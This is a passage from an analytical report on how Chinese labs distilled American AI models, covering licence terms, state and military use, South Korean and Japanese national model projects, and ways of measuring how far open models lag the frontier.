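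The difference is that R1's licence permits distillation. It is the MIT licence, a short standard licence that also lets people change and sell the software. Perplexity and Nvidia could download the weights, so they needed no false accounts.

Other Chinese licences have more conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Under Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-72B, anyone who releases a model trained on Qwen's output must credit Qwen, and companies with more than 100 million monthly users must request a separate licence. None of these conditions resembles the American ban on building competitors.

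The comparison supports the ministry's claim that distillation is normal, but not its claim of a double standard, at least under the contracts as they stand. The ministry has a better argument about openness, since Chinese companies publish weights that American competitors can use, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed and hide those models' reasoning. But DeepSeek and Moonshot chose to release their weights, and their choice does not oblige Anthropic to do the same.

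Many American companies would lose out if Washington responded by cutting them off from Chinese models. China's Ministry of Commerce says that nearly 200 American start-ups urged the US government not to do so, and that large American companies defend distillation as a common technique.

### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

Anthropic can see only the traffic that reaches Claude, but Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its investigation, published by AsiaOne, found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Researchers were using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. Companies were building software to automate this work, and specialist staff were preparing the material for training smaller Chinese models.

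These records are useful because their writers had no reason to exaggerate for an American audience. In some papers, such as those from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba, the researchers name the OpenAI models they used. But the 300 documents were chosen for their relevance, so they cannot show what share of Chinese developers distil American models, and publishing a method does not prove that a company used it in a product. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

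Reuters also looked for evidence of government policy and found that Beijing encourages distillation, but it found no document telling companies to distil American models. The clearest example of this encouragement is the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which eight government bodies issued together and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology posted on 7 January.

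Distillation plays only a small part in it. An appendix for manufacturers recommends doing the heavy work, "model training, fine-tuning, quantization, and distillation", on cloud computers and running lightweight models close to the machines. (Quantization stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory.) A factory might, for example, distil a large model into a small one that examines welds on the production line and must respond within milliseconds. The large model could just as well be a Chinese one, such as Qwen or DeepSeek, and the purpose is to make a model cheaper to run, as it was for Hinton and his colleagues in 2015.

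Another passage encourages manufacturers to work with outside companies on synthetic data and on "deep chain-of-thought datasets", which are collections of worked reasoning about industrial problems. The policy also sets a target of 100 high-quality industrial datasets by 2027. A data company could meet some of this demand with answers from Claude or GPT, since the policy does not specify where the reasoning must come from. That gives suppliers a possible motive to copy American models, but the policy does not instruct them to do so. It also offers little support for the American agencies' statement that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, because officials can promote a technique without knowing whose models a company applies it to.

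### Use by the Chinese army and police

American officials worry about who will use the copied abilities next. SCSP examined links between the Chinese state and four of the accused companies. It found documented use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models by state bodies or in state research, but only indirect state ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. Most of the government use dates from 2025 and 2026, after DeepSeek released R1.

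SCSP describes a path that runs from an American API through a reseller to a Chinese model, and then to a government system. Open weights make the last step easy, because a ministry can run the model without the developer's help. SCSP says it has not traced the whole path for every model. Its evidence shows that the Chinese state uses models from companies accused of distillation, but not which of those models' abilities came from Claude or GPT, or whether the state would have used the models less without those abilities.

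In a separate review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, Reuters found that military researchers had trained their own systems directly on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*. The resulting models are small and specialised and can run locally, which would suit an army that doesn't want to send data outside its own systems.

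Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some state users' data abroad. Anthropic found surveillance records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu among the requests that Moonshot passed to Claude. A user probably affiliated with the Chinese army asked whether one person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek passed on requests from engineers building a case system for a city police force, including a tool that compares people's movements with police records. It also passed on working passwords for a database belonging to a Russian government agency linked to the defence ministry. These users thought they were using Chinese models, but they were getting help from Claude and revealing their work to an American company.

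## Use by national model projects outside China

Developers in South Korea and Japan can buy Claude, GPT and Gemini under their own names, so they don't need resellers or false accounts. Their governments still fund domestic models. In June 2025 South Korea launched a competition to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. According to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), the goal was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading frontier models. Japan funds two public research efforts, Swallow and LLM-jp, which publish their models' weights and some of their training data.

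### Why build a model that is for sale elsewhere

The strongest reason for countries to build their own models is that they can lose access to American ones. In June 2026, an American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models worldwide, and allied governments lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the US government can now revoke it. In September, South Korea's science ministry chose a group led by Naver Cloud to build a domestic model for cybersecurity (The Korea Times, 2026).

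Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries can go much further than this. The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind such models. They recommend that smaller states control where models run, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool their resources with neighbours.

American models already write good Korean, which weakens the language argument for building a national model. Researchers at Seoul National University gave Korean and foreign models 9,396 questions in Korean, according to the Korean news report *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'* (서, 2026). The best foreign model beat the best Korean one in all seven parts of the test, by 3.7 percentage points in basic science and by 23.6 in common-sense reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 came first in four parts, GPT-5.5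 in two and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 in one. The Korean entries included LG's EXAONE 4.0 and SK Telecom's A.X 4.0, which are older than the models those companies entered in the national competition, so the gap today may be smaller.

A domestic model can still be cheaper to run. Upstage, a start-up in the competition, designed its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the tokenizers of global models split the same Korean text into 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens. At equal prices per token, a Korean ministry would pay 20 to 90 percent more to process the same documents with a global model.

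Upstage also argues that a model can be fluent in Korean and still answer from a "foreign frame". In a blind comparison on 835 turns of Korean conversation, reviewers preferred Solar Open 2 in 44.1% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 26.6%. Solar Open 2's lead was widest where the right answer depends on Korean norms, such as which perspective a disputed Korean issue deserves. Upstage ran the test itself, and the comparison was with a Chinese model, so the results don't show how Claude or GPT would have done.

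### Which uses the developers rely on

These projects use American models and testers mainly to evaluate their own models. In the second round of the Korean competition, 25 of the 100 points came from an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to 서 (2026) in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두*. In Japan, the LLM-jp team used GPT-5.4 to grade its latest models, as the National Institute of Informatics announced in *Release of New Japanese LLMs*. The larger model scored 7.82 out of 10 on a test of Japanese conversation, while GPT-4o, a much older model than GPT-5.4, scored 7.29.

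Upstage compared Solar Open 2 with two small, cheap American models. Its average over nine Korean tests was 85.4, compared with 80.8 for GPT-5.4 mini and 69.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the lead over GPT-5.4 mini comes from Ko-GDPval, Upstage's own set of 170 Korean office tasks, on which Solar Open 2 scored 86.8 and GPT-5.4 mini 59.4. Without that test, the lead shrinks from 4.6 points to 1.8. Upstage had trained its model on thousands of synthetic office tasks, including Korean ones, which probably gave it an advantage on Ko-GDPval.

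Solar Open 2 still appears to be well short of the government's 95% target in programming. It repaired 70.4% of the programs in SWE-bench Verified, about 87% of the leading models' score in DeepSeek's V4 comparison, although its developer and DeepSeek used different test set-ups.

The projects use open-weight models for training data. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes Upstage's first competition model. The Swallow team at the Institute of Science Tokyo has built Japanese models on weights from Google and OpenAI, and describes them in *Gemma-2-Llama Swallow* (2025) and *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026).

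| Model | Starting weights | Models that wrote training text | Terms on the borrowed material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open | Random | Upstage's Solar Pro 2 and unnamed open models | Permissive licences |
| Solar Open 2 | 2.3% from Solar Open, the rest random | Not named | Not stated |
| Gemma-2-Llama Swallow | Google's Gemma 2 | Meta's Llama 3.3 (code), Gemma 2 (conversation) | Google's Gemma terms and Meta's Llama 3.3 licence |
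| GPT-OSS Swallow | OpenAI's gpt-oss | gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, which allows any use |
| LLM-jp-4 | Random | Not named | Not stated |

Upstage's first report reveals much more about teacher models than its second does. For Solar Open, the company produced 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, nearly a quarter of the pre-training data. For Solar Open 2, it raised the synthetic share to 60%, but it says only that "capable agent models" produced the examples of office work and does not disclose what went into the general fine-tuning. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that Upstage used a closed American model, but these omissions are not evidence that it did.

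Solar Open's developers also used other companies' models to sort questions by difficulty. They gave the same questions to Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, Alibaba's Qwen-3-30B and their own Solar Pro 2, on the theory that strong models disagree more on harder questions. They then had a model compare pairs of questions and label the harder one, trained a small classifier on those labels, and used it to choose questions for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

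These reports hardly mention help with engineering. Upstage lists Claude Code among five agent programs in which its model practised repairing software. Such programs supply the tools and working environment, and developers can connect them to other companies' models, so Claude Code's inclusion doesn't show that Claude wrote any of the training examples.

### What synthetic text added in Japanese

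Japanese has far more text online than most languages, but far less than English. LLM-jp gathered 700 billion tokens of Japanese for its latest models and 17.8 trillion of English. Good Japanese examples of requests with answers are even scarcer. Early on, developers translated English collections of these examples. *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) argues that these collections were outdated and poorly translated, and describes using GPT-4 to write examples directly in Japanese.

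The Swallow team went back to translation a year later but translated only the requests. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, began with a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. They did the following:

1. They removed toxic conversations, which left 732,392.
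2. They kept only the first message of each conversation and deleted duplicates, which left 453,889 requests.
3. They translated the requests into Japanese with DeepL, a commercial translation service.
4. They had Llama 3.1 405B answer every request in Japanese, and separately had Gemma 2 27B do the same.
5. They threw out answers longer than 2,000 tokens, which were usually repetitive.

This gave them two sets of about 450,000 examples. All five models they fine-tuned on these sets became much better at following instructions in Japanese. The models could write stories, play roles and answer science questions, but remained weak on requests that required knowledge of Japanese culture. In the Shanghai experiments, too, training on another model's answers had improved a model's methods more than its knowledge of facts.

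Translated requests have their own bias, because they reflect what the original users wanted to know. A request for a Thanksgiving menu is still about Thanksgiving after it is translated into Japanese, so even a fluent answer gives the student model no information about New Year's food in Osaka.

The Gemma-2-Llama Swallow team made large gains on local tests by training Gemma 2 on more Japanese text and then teaching it to imitate the answers of Gemma 2 27B. The table compares the Swallow models with Google's own fine-tuned versions on a scale from 0 to 1.

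| Size | Japanese conversation | Other Japanese tasks | English tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 0.569 → 0.597 | 0.392 → 0.424 | 0.489 → 0.431 |
| 9 billion weights | 0.736 → 0.749 | 0.536 → 0.546 | 0.649 → 0.611 |

The gains in Japanese are modest and reflect both the extra Japanese text and the imitated answers. The losses in English are larger. The team suspects they occurred because the fine-tuning included no English examples. Its 27-billion-weight model, the same size as its teacher, did not improve in conversation.

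Knowledge of Japan improved much more when the team used a large amount of real Japanese text. Before fine-tuning, it trained gpt-oss on another 400 billion tokens, nearly half of them from Japanese web pages. On a test of knowledge about Japan, the smaller GPT-OSS Swallow model gained 13.0 points over OpenAI's original and the larger one gained 11.4. The training data also included synthetic questions and answers drawn from Japanese web pages and Wikipedia, so the web pages themselves may not account for all of the gain.

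Local training can also damage skills that the original model had. The larger GPT-OSS Swallow model lost 8.6 points on an English test of graduate-level science, and the team has not yet found out why. *JOR-Bench* (2026) compares Swallow models based on Alibaba's Qwen3 with the originals on planning problems like those a factory or a shipping company might face. At 32 billion weights, the Swallow model averaged 7.4 points lower than Qwen3 in Japanese and 13.7 points lower in English, although it scored 25.6 points higher in Japanese on one especially hard set of problems.

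### Why friendly developers face the same ban

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to build competing models and make no exception for allied countries, so their bans also apply to a national project that aims to match frontier models.

Public projects also have more to lose from breaking an AI provider's terms than a company that keeps its methods secret. They publish their data and want businesses to build on their models, and a business will hesitate if OpenAI might object to how a model was trained. Researchers could make the GPT-4 examples of 2024 cheaply, but a developer that trained a commercial chatbot on them would have had to consider OpenAI's terms.

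Ma and colleagues started from a collection that has a permissive licence but contains answers from closed models as well as open ones. They kept the human requests and discarded every original answer, citing both quality and licensing.

In a parallel English experiment, Ma and colleagues got better training answers from a newer open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, than from older models, some of them closed. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4 score it out of 10. It scored 4.15 after training on the best of the original answers and 6.82 after training on the new ones. Excluding closed models as teachers did not lower quality in this comparison, but the original answers dated from mid-2023, and a current Claude or GPT model might well have been a better teacher than Llama. Ma and colleagues also still used a closed model, GPT-4, to grade their tests.

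Open-weight teacher models can also come with conditions. The Japanese Swallow team used Meta's Llama 3.3 to write programming examples for a model built on Gemma, Google's open-weight model. The finished model therefore falls under both Meta's licence and Google's terms, and the team put "Llama" in its name. Google supplied the computing power for the training, although its terms for Gemini forbid customers to build competing models.

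The GPT-OSS Swallow team selected and rebuilt its training data so that it could release the model under Apache 2.0. It took the starting weights, reasoning traces and answers from gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released under the same licence, so it didn't need anyone's permission. This approach limits the team to the models OpenAI chooses to release, which are weaker than the ones it sells.

These projects may also gain some of a closed model's ability indirectly, through other models distilled from it. Anthropic has accused Zhipu and Alibaba, whose models Upstage used to sort its questions, of distilling Claude. A Korean company that trained on text from a model distilled from Claude could benefit from Claude's answers without agreeing to Anthropic's terms. Nothing published shows that this happened with Solar Open. The two Chinese models Upstage used date from 2025, and Anthropic's figures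 for those companies cover 2026.

### South Korea's argument over "from scratch"

South Korea set out to end its technological, cultural and economic dependence on foreign AI, according to Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. The government therefore needed a rule for how much foreign material a Korean model may contain. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) sets out the science ministry's version, which has three parts:

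- Technically, a team must train its model from scratch, with an architecture, data and learning process of its own. It may use open-source tools.
- As a matter of policy, the model must be free of outside licensing constraints, so that the country keeps control of it.
- As a matter of ethics, the team must be transparent and obey the open-source licences of whatever it uses.

Five teams presented models in December 2025, and critics soon accused some of them of copying. The most serious case concerned Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs South Korea's main search portal. AJP reported in *Naver's sovereign AI plan questioned over use of China's open-source technology* that Naver Cloud's model used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder turns an image into numbers that a language model can process.

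The evidence was a comparison of weights. Cosine similarity treats two sets of weights as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 100% for identical sets and usually close to 0 for large encoders that two teams trained separately. Lee reports a result of 99.51% for Naver's and Qwen's encoders in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*. Asia Business Daily reported that Naver admitted using Qwen's encoder but told the ministry that it had its own.

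On 15 January 2026 the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud for failing the technical test, because it had not trained the encoder from newly initialised weights. The ministry accepted that the encoder's licence imposed no constraints. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said a team using an open model had to "completely reset the weights" and rebuild them with its own data. On points alone, only NC AI, a team led by a games company's AI subsidiary, would have been eliminated. Naver accepted the decision and said it would not try to rejoin.

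In practice, the ministry has been much stricter about borrowed weights than about borrowed text or designs. Solar Open advanced to the next round even though Upstage modelled parts of its architecture on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Zhipu's GLM-4.5, and trained it on a large amount of text written by other developers' models. Of Japan's projects, GPT-OSS Swallow would fail under the same rule because it starts from OpenAI's weights. LLM-jp-4 starts from random weights but uses architectures published by Meta and Alibaba, so whether it passed would depend on how literally the ministry read the rule's wording about a team's own architecture.

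There is a case for treating foreign weights more strictly than training text written by foreign models. A team that has trained every part of its model can also train the next version, whereas Naver could not have reproduced Qwen's encoder without Alibaba's data and methods. But Alibaba could not have switched off a copy that Naver already held, so the model's day-to-day independence was never at much risk. And if the ability to build the next version is what matters, a team that needs foreign models to write its training text is also dependent, at least until its own models are good enough to replace them.

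The dispute made the competition less attractive. The ministry offered a place to a new team, but Naver Cloud, Kakao and NC AI said they were not considering it, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). The place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up. In August, Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31, but the ministry still eliminated Motif. Reviews by experts and users counted for 60 of the 100 points. Motif objected and asked for its detailed scores, as Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*.

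The government expects to choose the competition's two finalists in February 2027 and to start a separate 4.7 trillion won programme for a frontier model in March, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. It has not yet decided how the two efforts will divide the work.

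## How much of China's progress depends on American models

Estimates of how much Claude and GPT contributed to Chinese models differ widely, and they rest on indirect evidence. US officials can't require DeepSeek or Moonshot to explain where their models came from, whereas South Korea's science ministry could require this of the teams in its competition.

### The rival claims

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the six named companies' model development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. In the Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, an American official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. These claims differ, because a company could build its strategy around Claude's answers and still get most of its improvement from something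 else. The volume of requests is evidence of what the companies were trying to do, but it doesn't measure how much their models improved as a result.

Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed the official's view, telling Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Some of China's critics are also more cautious than the official. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

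The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. Moonshot had already denied distilling Kimi K3. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, said in July that the improvement came from original work on the model's architecture. He said one new training technique gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as the company would otherwise get from 40 trillion. The same report describes a post by Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI. Ball attacked the release of K3's weights but accepted, with no obvious incentive to do so, that distillation could not account for the model's performance.

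*正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (胡, 2026), a commentary in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, goes further and argues that a company can't build a top model by copying another, just as a student can't get top marks by copying homework. But a model trained on another model's outputs can surpass it through filtering and reinforcement learning. The commentary also cites Kimi K3's published architecture as proof of originality, although a company can train an original architecture on another model's outputs.

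### What the reported volumes could buy

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, examined Anthropic's first figures in his newsletter Interconnects in February. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together had 150 to 400 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 team had used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and Lambert thought ten times as many would be reasonable. The two companies therefore had enough text to improve their models meaningfully.

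He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect, but their size alone does not show this. On his assumption, they would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion can be enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into another model. The content of DeepSeek's requests better supports his conclusion. Some were for grading and others for safer answers to politically sensitive questions, and neither kind would supply many worked solutions.

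Anthropic's later counts are much larger. On the same assumption, Alibaba's roughly 157 million exchanges would total 1.6 to 3.9 trillion tokens. The amount of useful text must be far smaller, because a coding agent typically resends the conversation so far with every request, so the same file can appear hundreds of times.

Even so, Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial to these companies. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so Claude's answers cannot replace them. The developer has to generate those attempts on its own chips, which takes most of the computing power. Researchers have also found that a stronger teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse. Lambert saw access to American models largely as a way around the chip shortage, since a laboratory can have Claude process its data and keep its own chips for training. His argument about Claude's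 answers applies less to the tasks and grades that companies such as Zhipu got from Claude, because reinforcement learning uses those directly.

### How a score gap becomes months

To say that distillation closed the gap, one first has to measure the gap, and that requires putting models that took different tests on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, the firm's page on open-weight models, describes its Progress Index as using the same method. Each model gets an ability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope s, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. In the usual form, a model's expected score is

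1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores.

One way to convert a gap in points into months is to divide it by the rate at which the top score rises. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. SCSP gives a score of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. At 14 points a year, that five-point gap is about 4.3 months.

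The other way to measure the gap is to look up when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) places K3's preliminary ECI score between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI released those models on 5 February and 5 March, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind.

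The two methods don't always give the same result. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months. The results probably differ because the top score rises in jumps. When Anthropic releases a much better model, the gap in points widens the same day, but the time since an American model first reached Kimi's score grows by only one day.

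*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the second method with the Progress Index and counts from the day a model's weights become public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi still led the open-weight models on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Measuring the lag on release day therefore gives the shortest figure.

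Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete to estimate that closed models were about 4.4 months ahead of open ones. The length of the tasks closed models could complete doubled every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models could.

| Measure | What it compares | Lag | Source |
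|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| ECI | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| ECI | Kimi K3 when announced | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Kimi K3 when announced | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3 when its weights came out | 95 days | Raschka |
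| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| METR task lengths | Open-weight and closed models | 4.4 months | Mozilla |

K3 was anywhere from five weeks to more than five months behind, depending on the index, largely because the indexes test different things. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 is strong at both. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

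Private tests also tend to show a longer lag than public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 8 to 10 months behind the frontier on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

Trend lines have been a poor guide to when the gap will close. In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index to zero. On the predicted day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the related Progress Index.

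### Why a narrower gap does not show its cause

The gap narrowed and then widened again. SCSP reads it from Epoch's chart as about 26 ECI points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 in November 2025. It narrowed fastest before any of the campaigns that Anthropic has dated, although Microsoft had already seen suspicious data collection through OpenAI's API in 2024. The gap widened during 2025, when the American agencies say more Chinese companies began distilling, but it might have widened further without distillation. SCSP favours action against distillation but accepts that benchmark scores alone cannot separate its effects from those of China's own engineering.

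Chinese companies' access to computing power was changing too. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. But Just Security describes how Chinese laboratories have also used smuggled chips and data centres in other countries. In February a senior American official said the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. A chart of Chinese progress would not show how much came from those chips and how much came from Claude.

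Chips are not enough either. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on 1 December, by Raschka's measure, and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon had shut down its advanced AI laboratory in July (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Podcast #21*), so the loss of researchers may have mattered more than the supply of chips.

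Published research helps laboratories catch up even when they don't copy another model's answers. After OpenAI showed with o1 that long reasoning worked, several other companies built reasoning models within months. In an earlier case cited by Epoch AI, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, seven months after its release. Researchers also carry methods from one employer to another. Epoch doubts that hiring gives Chinese companies much of an advantage, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

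The measured gap also depends on what the American companies choose to release. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models in the summer of 2026. If so, K3 looked closer to the frontier than it was.

Even perfect records might not yield a single percentage for distillation, because its effect depends on the other causes. Suppose a company's model would score 50 without Claude's answers or a better base model, 55 with only the answers, 60 with only the better base, and 75 with both. Removing the answers would lower the score by 15 points and removing the better base would lower it by 20, which adds up to more than the 25 points the company gained. The answers add 5 points if they are counted first and 15 if they are counted after the better base, so the share credited to distillation depends on the order.

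### What each kind of evidence can establish

Release dates are most useful for ruling out explanations. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, hardly enough time to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion weights. If Moonshot used Fable, as the agencies allege, it probably did so in the last stages of training. Earlier Claude models could have contributed more.

Dates are much weaker evidence that distillation did happen. scaling01 noticed that scores from the leading Chinese laboratories had been rising faster than those from American ones since about August to October 2025, and considered whether this marked the start of large-scale distillation. The same analysis lists other explanations: catching up is easier than leading, the index covers skills that reinforcement learning improves readily, and the comparison used the two fastest-improving Chinese companies.

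Similar outputs can show that one model was trained on another's text. If a Chinese model introduces itself as Claude, its training data probably included Claude's answers. But those answers could have come from web pages or from a third model that someone else had distilled from Claude. Similarity is also a poor measure of how much a model gained, since the 2023 Berkeley study found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers could pick up its style without much of its ability.

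Controlled experiments come closest to measuring the benefit. Epoch AI studied the effect of DeepSeek distilling R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Without distillation, a model would have needed several times as much pre-training to do as well on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and at least a hundred times as much to do as well on MATH, a set of competition problems. The distilled model's size also mattered. The version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME, not far below R1's 79.8%, but the version with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

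Distillation saves less computing when a model has to cover many subjects. Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with about a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

If that guess is right, distillation could be the largest single reason that Chinese companies keep up, or one of several reasons of similar size. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold saving would make up 48% of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power (log 3 / log 10 = 0.48), and a sixfold saving would make up 78%. Both figures may be too high for a company that distils Claude, because the models distilled from R1 learned from its full reasoning, and Claude's is normally hidden. In Anthropic's own experiment, a student model learned less from summaries of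 reasoning than from the full reasoning.

The decisive experiment would be to train K3 twice, with and without American answers, and compare the results. Only Moonshot could do that.

Published training pipelines show what a company did for at least one model. Reuters found several that used OpenAI's models, but for small research projects rather than flagship products. Moonshot's technical report describes K3's architecture in detail, which supports the company's claim to have made real advances, but a description of the architecture can't establish where the fine-tuning examples came from. Leaked training records could, if they showed how many of Claude's answers survived filtering and which stage of training used them. The public accusations cite no such records.

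### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The cost figure that made DeepSeek famous comes from its December 2024 report on V3. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated in the report that this excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries. The figure covers only V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, although Just Security attributes it to R1. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the additional cost of training R1 at $294,000.

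The NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation. That cost was probably small. At roughly 22 cents per exchange, the earlier estimate for the February campaigns, DeepSeek could have bought 25 million exchanges for $5.6 million, twice the number Anthropic has attributed to it across both disclosures. The figure also excludes failed and exploratory training runs, which probably cost much more than the data. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu use far more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

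The agencies may instead mean what DeepSeek would have spent to develop the same abilities itself. That could be much more, but they don't estimate it. Either way, $5.6 million is a plausible price for one training run but a bad estimate of what it cost to build DeepSeek's models.

### Where R1's reasoning came from

Rumours that DeepSeek had distilled American models began with V3 (Fortune, 2025) and grew when R1 appeared. In its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denies training deliberately on OpenAI's outputs and describes V3's pre-training data as ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained text from OpenAI's models, so V3 might still have learned from those models indirectly. Peer reviewers could question DeepSeek's account but could not inspect the training data.

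An experiment in the same paper is better evidence than DeepSeek's assurances. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked solutions, and scored its answers with fixed rules. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. Other researchers have since produced similar improvements in smaller models. DeepSeek could therefore have taught a model to reason at this level without OpenAI's answers, although R1-Zero started from V3 and inherited whatever V3 had learned from the web.

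Training for the final R1 began with a few thousand worked examples. DeepSeek said in its January 2025 paper that it got some of them by prompting models for detailed answers, but it didn't name the models. Those models might have included OpenAI's, but OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, and DeepSeek had already achieved most of the improvement without it in R1-Zero.

The timing fits this account. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V3 at 9.8 months behind the frontier on the Intelligence Index. R1 came out a month later and was only 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. The two indexes differ, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but it came when DeepSeek added reasoning to a model it already had.

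Anthropic's counts don't show what went into R1. The 12.1 million exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek in September took place over 14 days in July 2026, eighteen months after R1's release. They also came too late for V4-Pro. yaroslavvb puts V4-Pro 2.2 months behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out on 17 February, so DeepSeek must have released it in late April. If the 150,000 exchanges disclosed in February were nearly all of DeepSeek's earlier use of Claude, the company got very close to the frontier with little help from Anthropic's models. But Anthropic's counts are minimums and cover only Claude.

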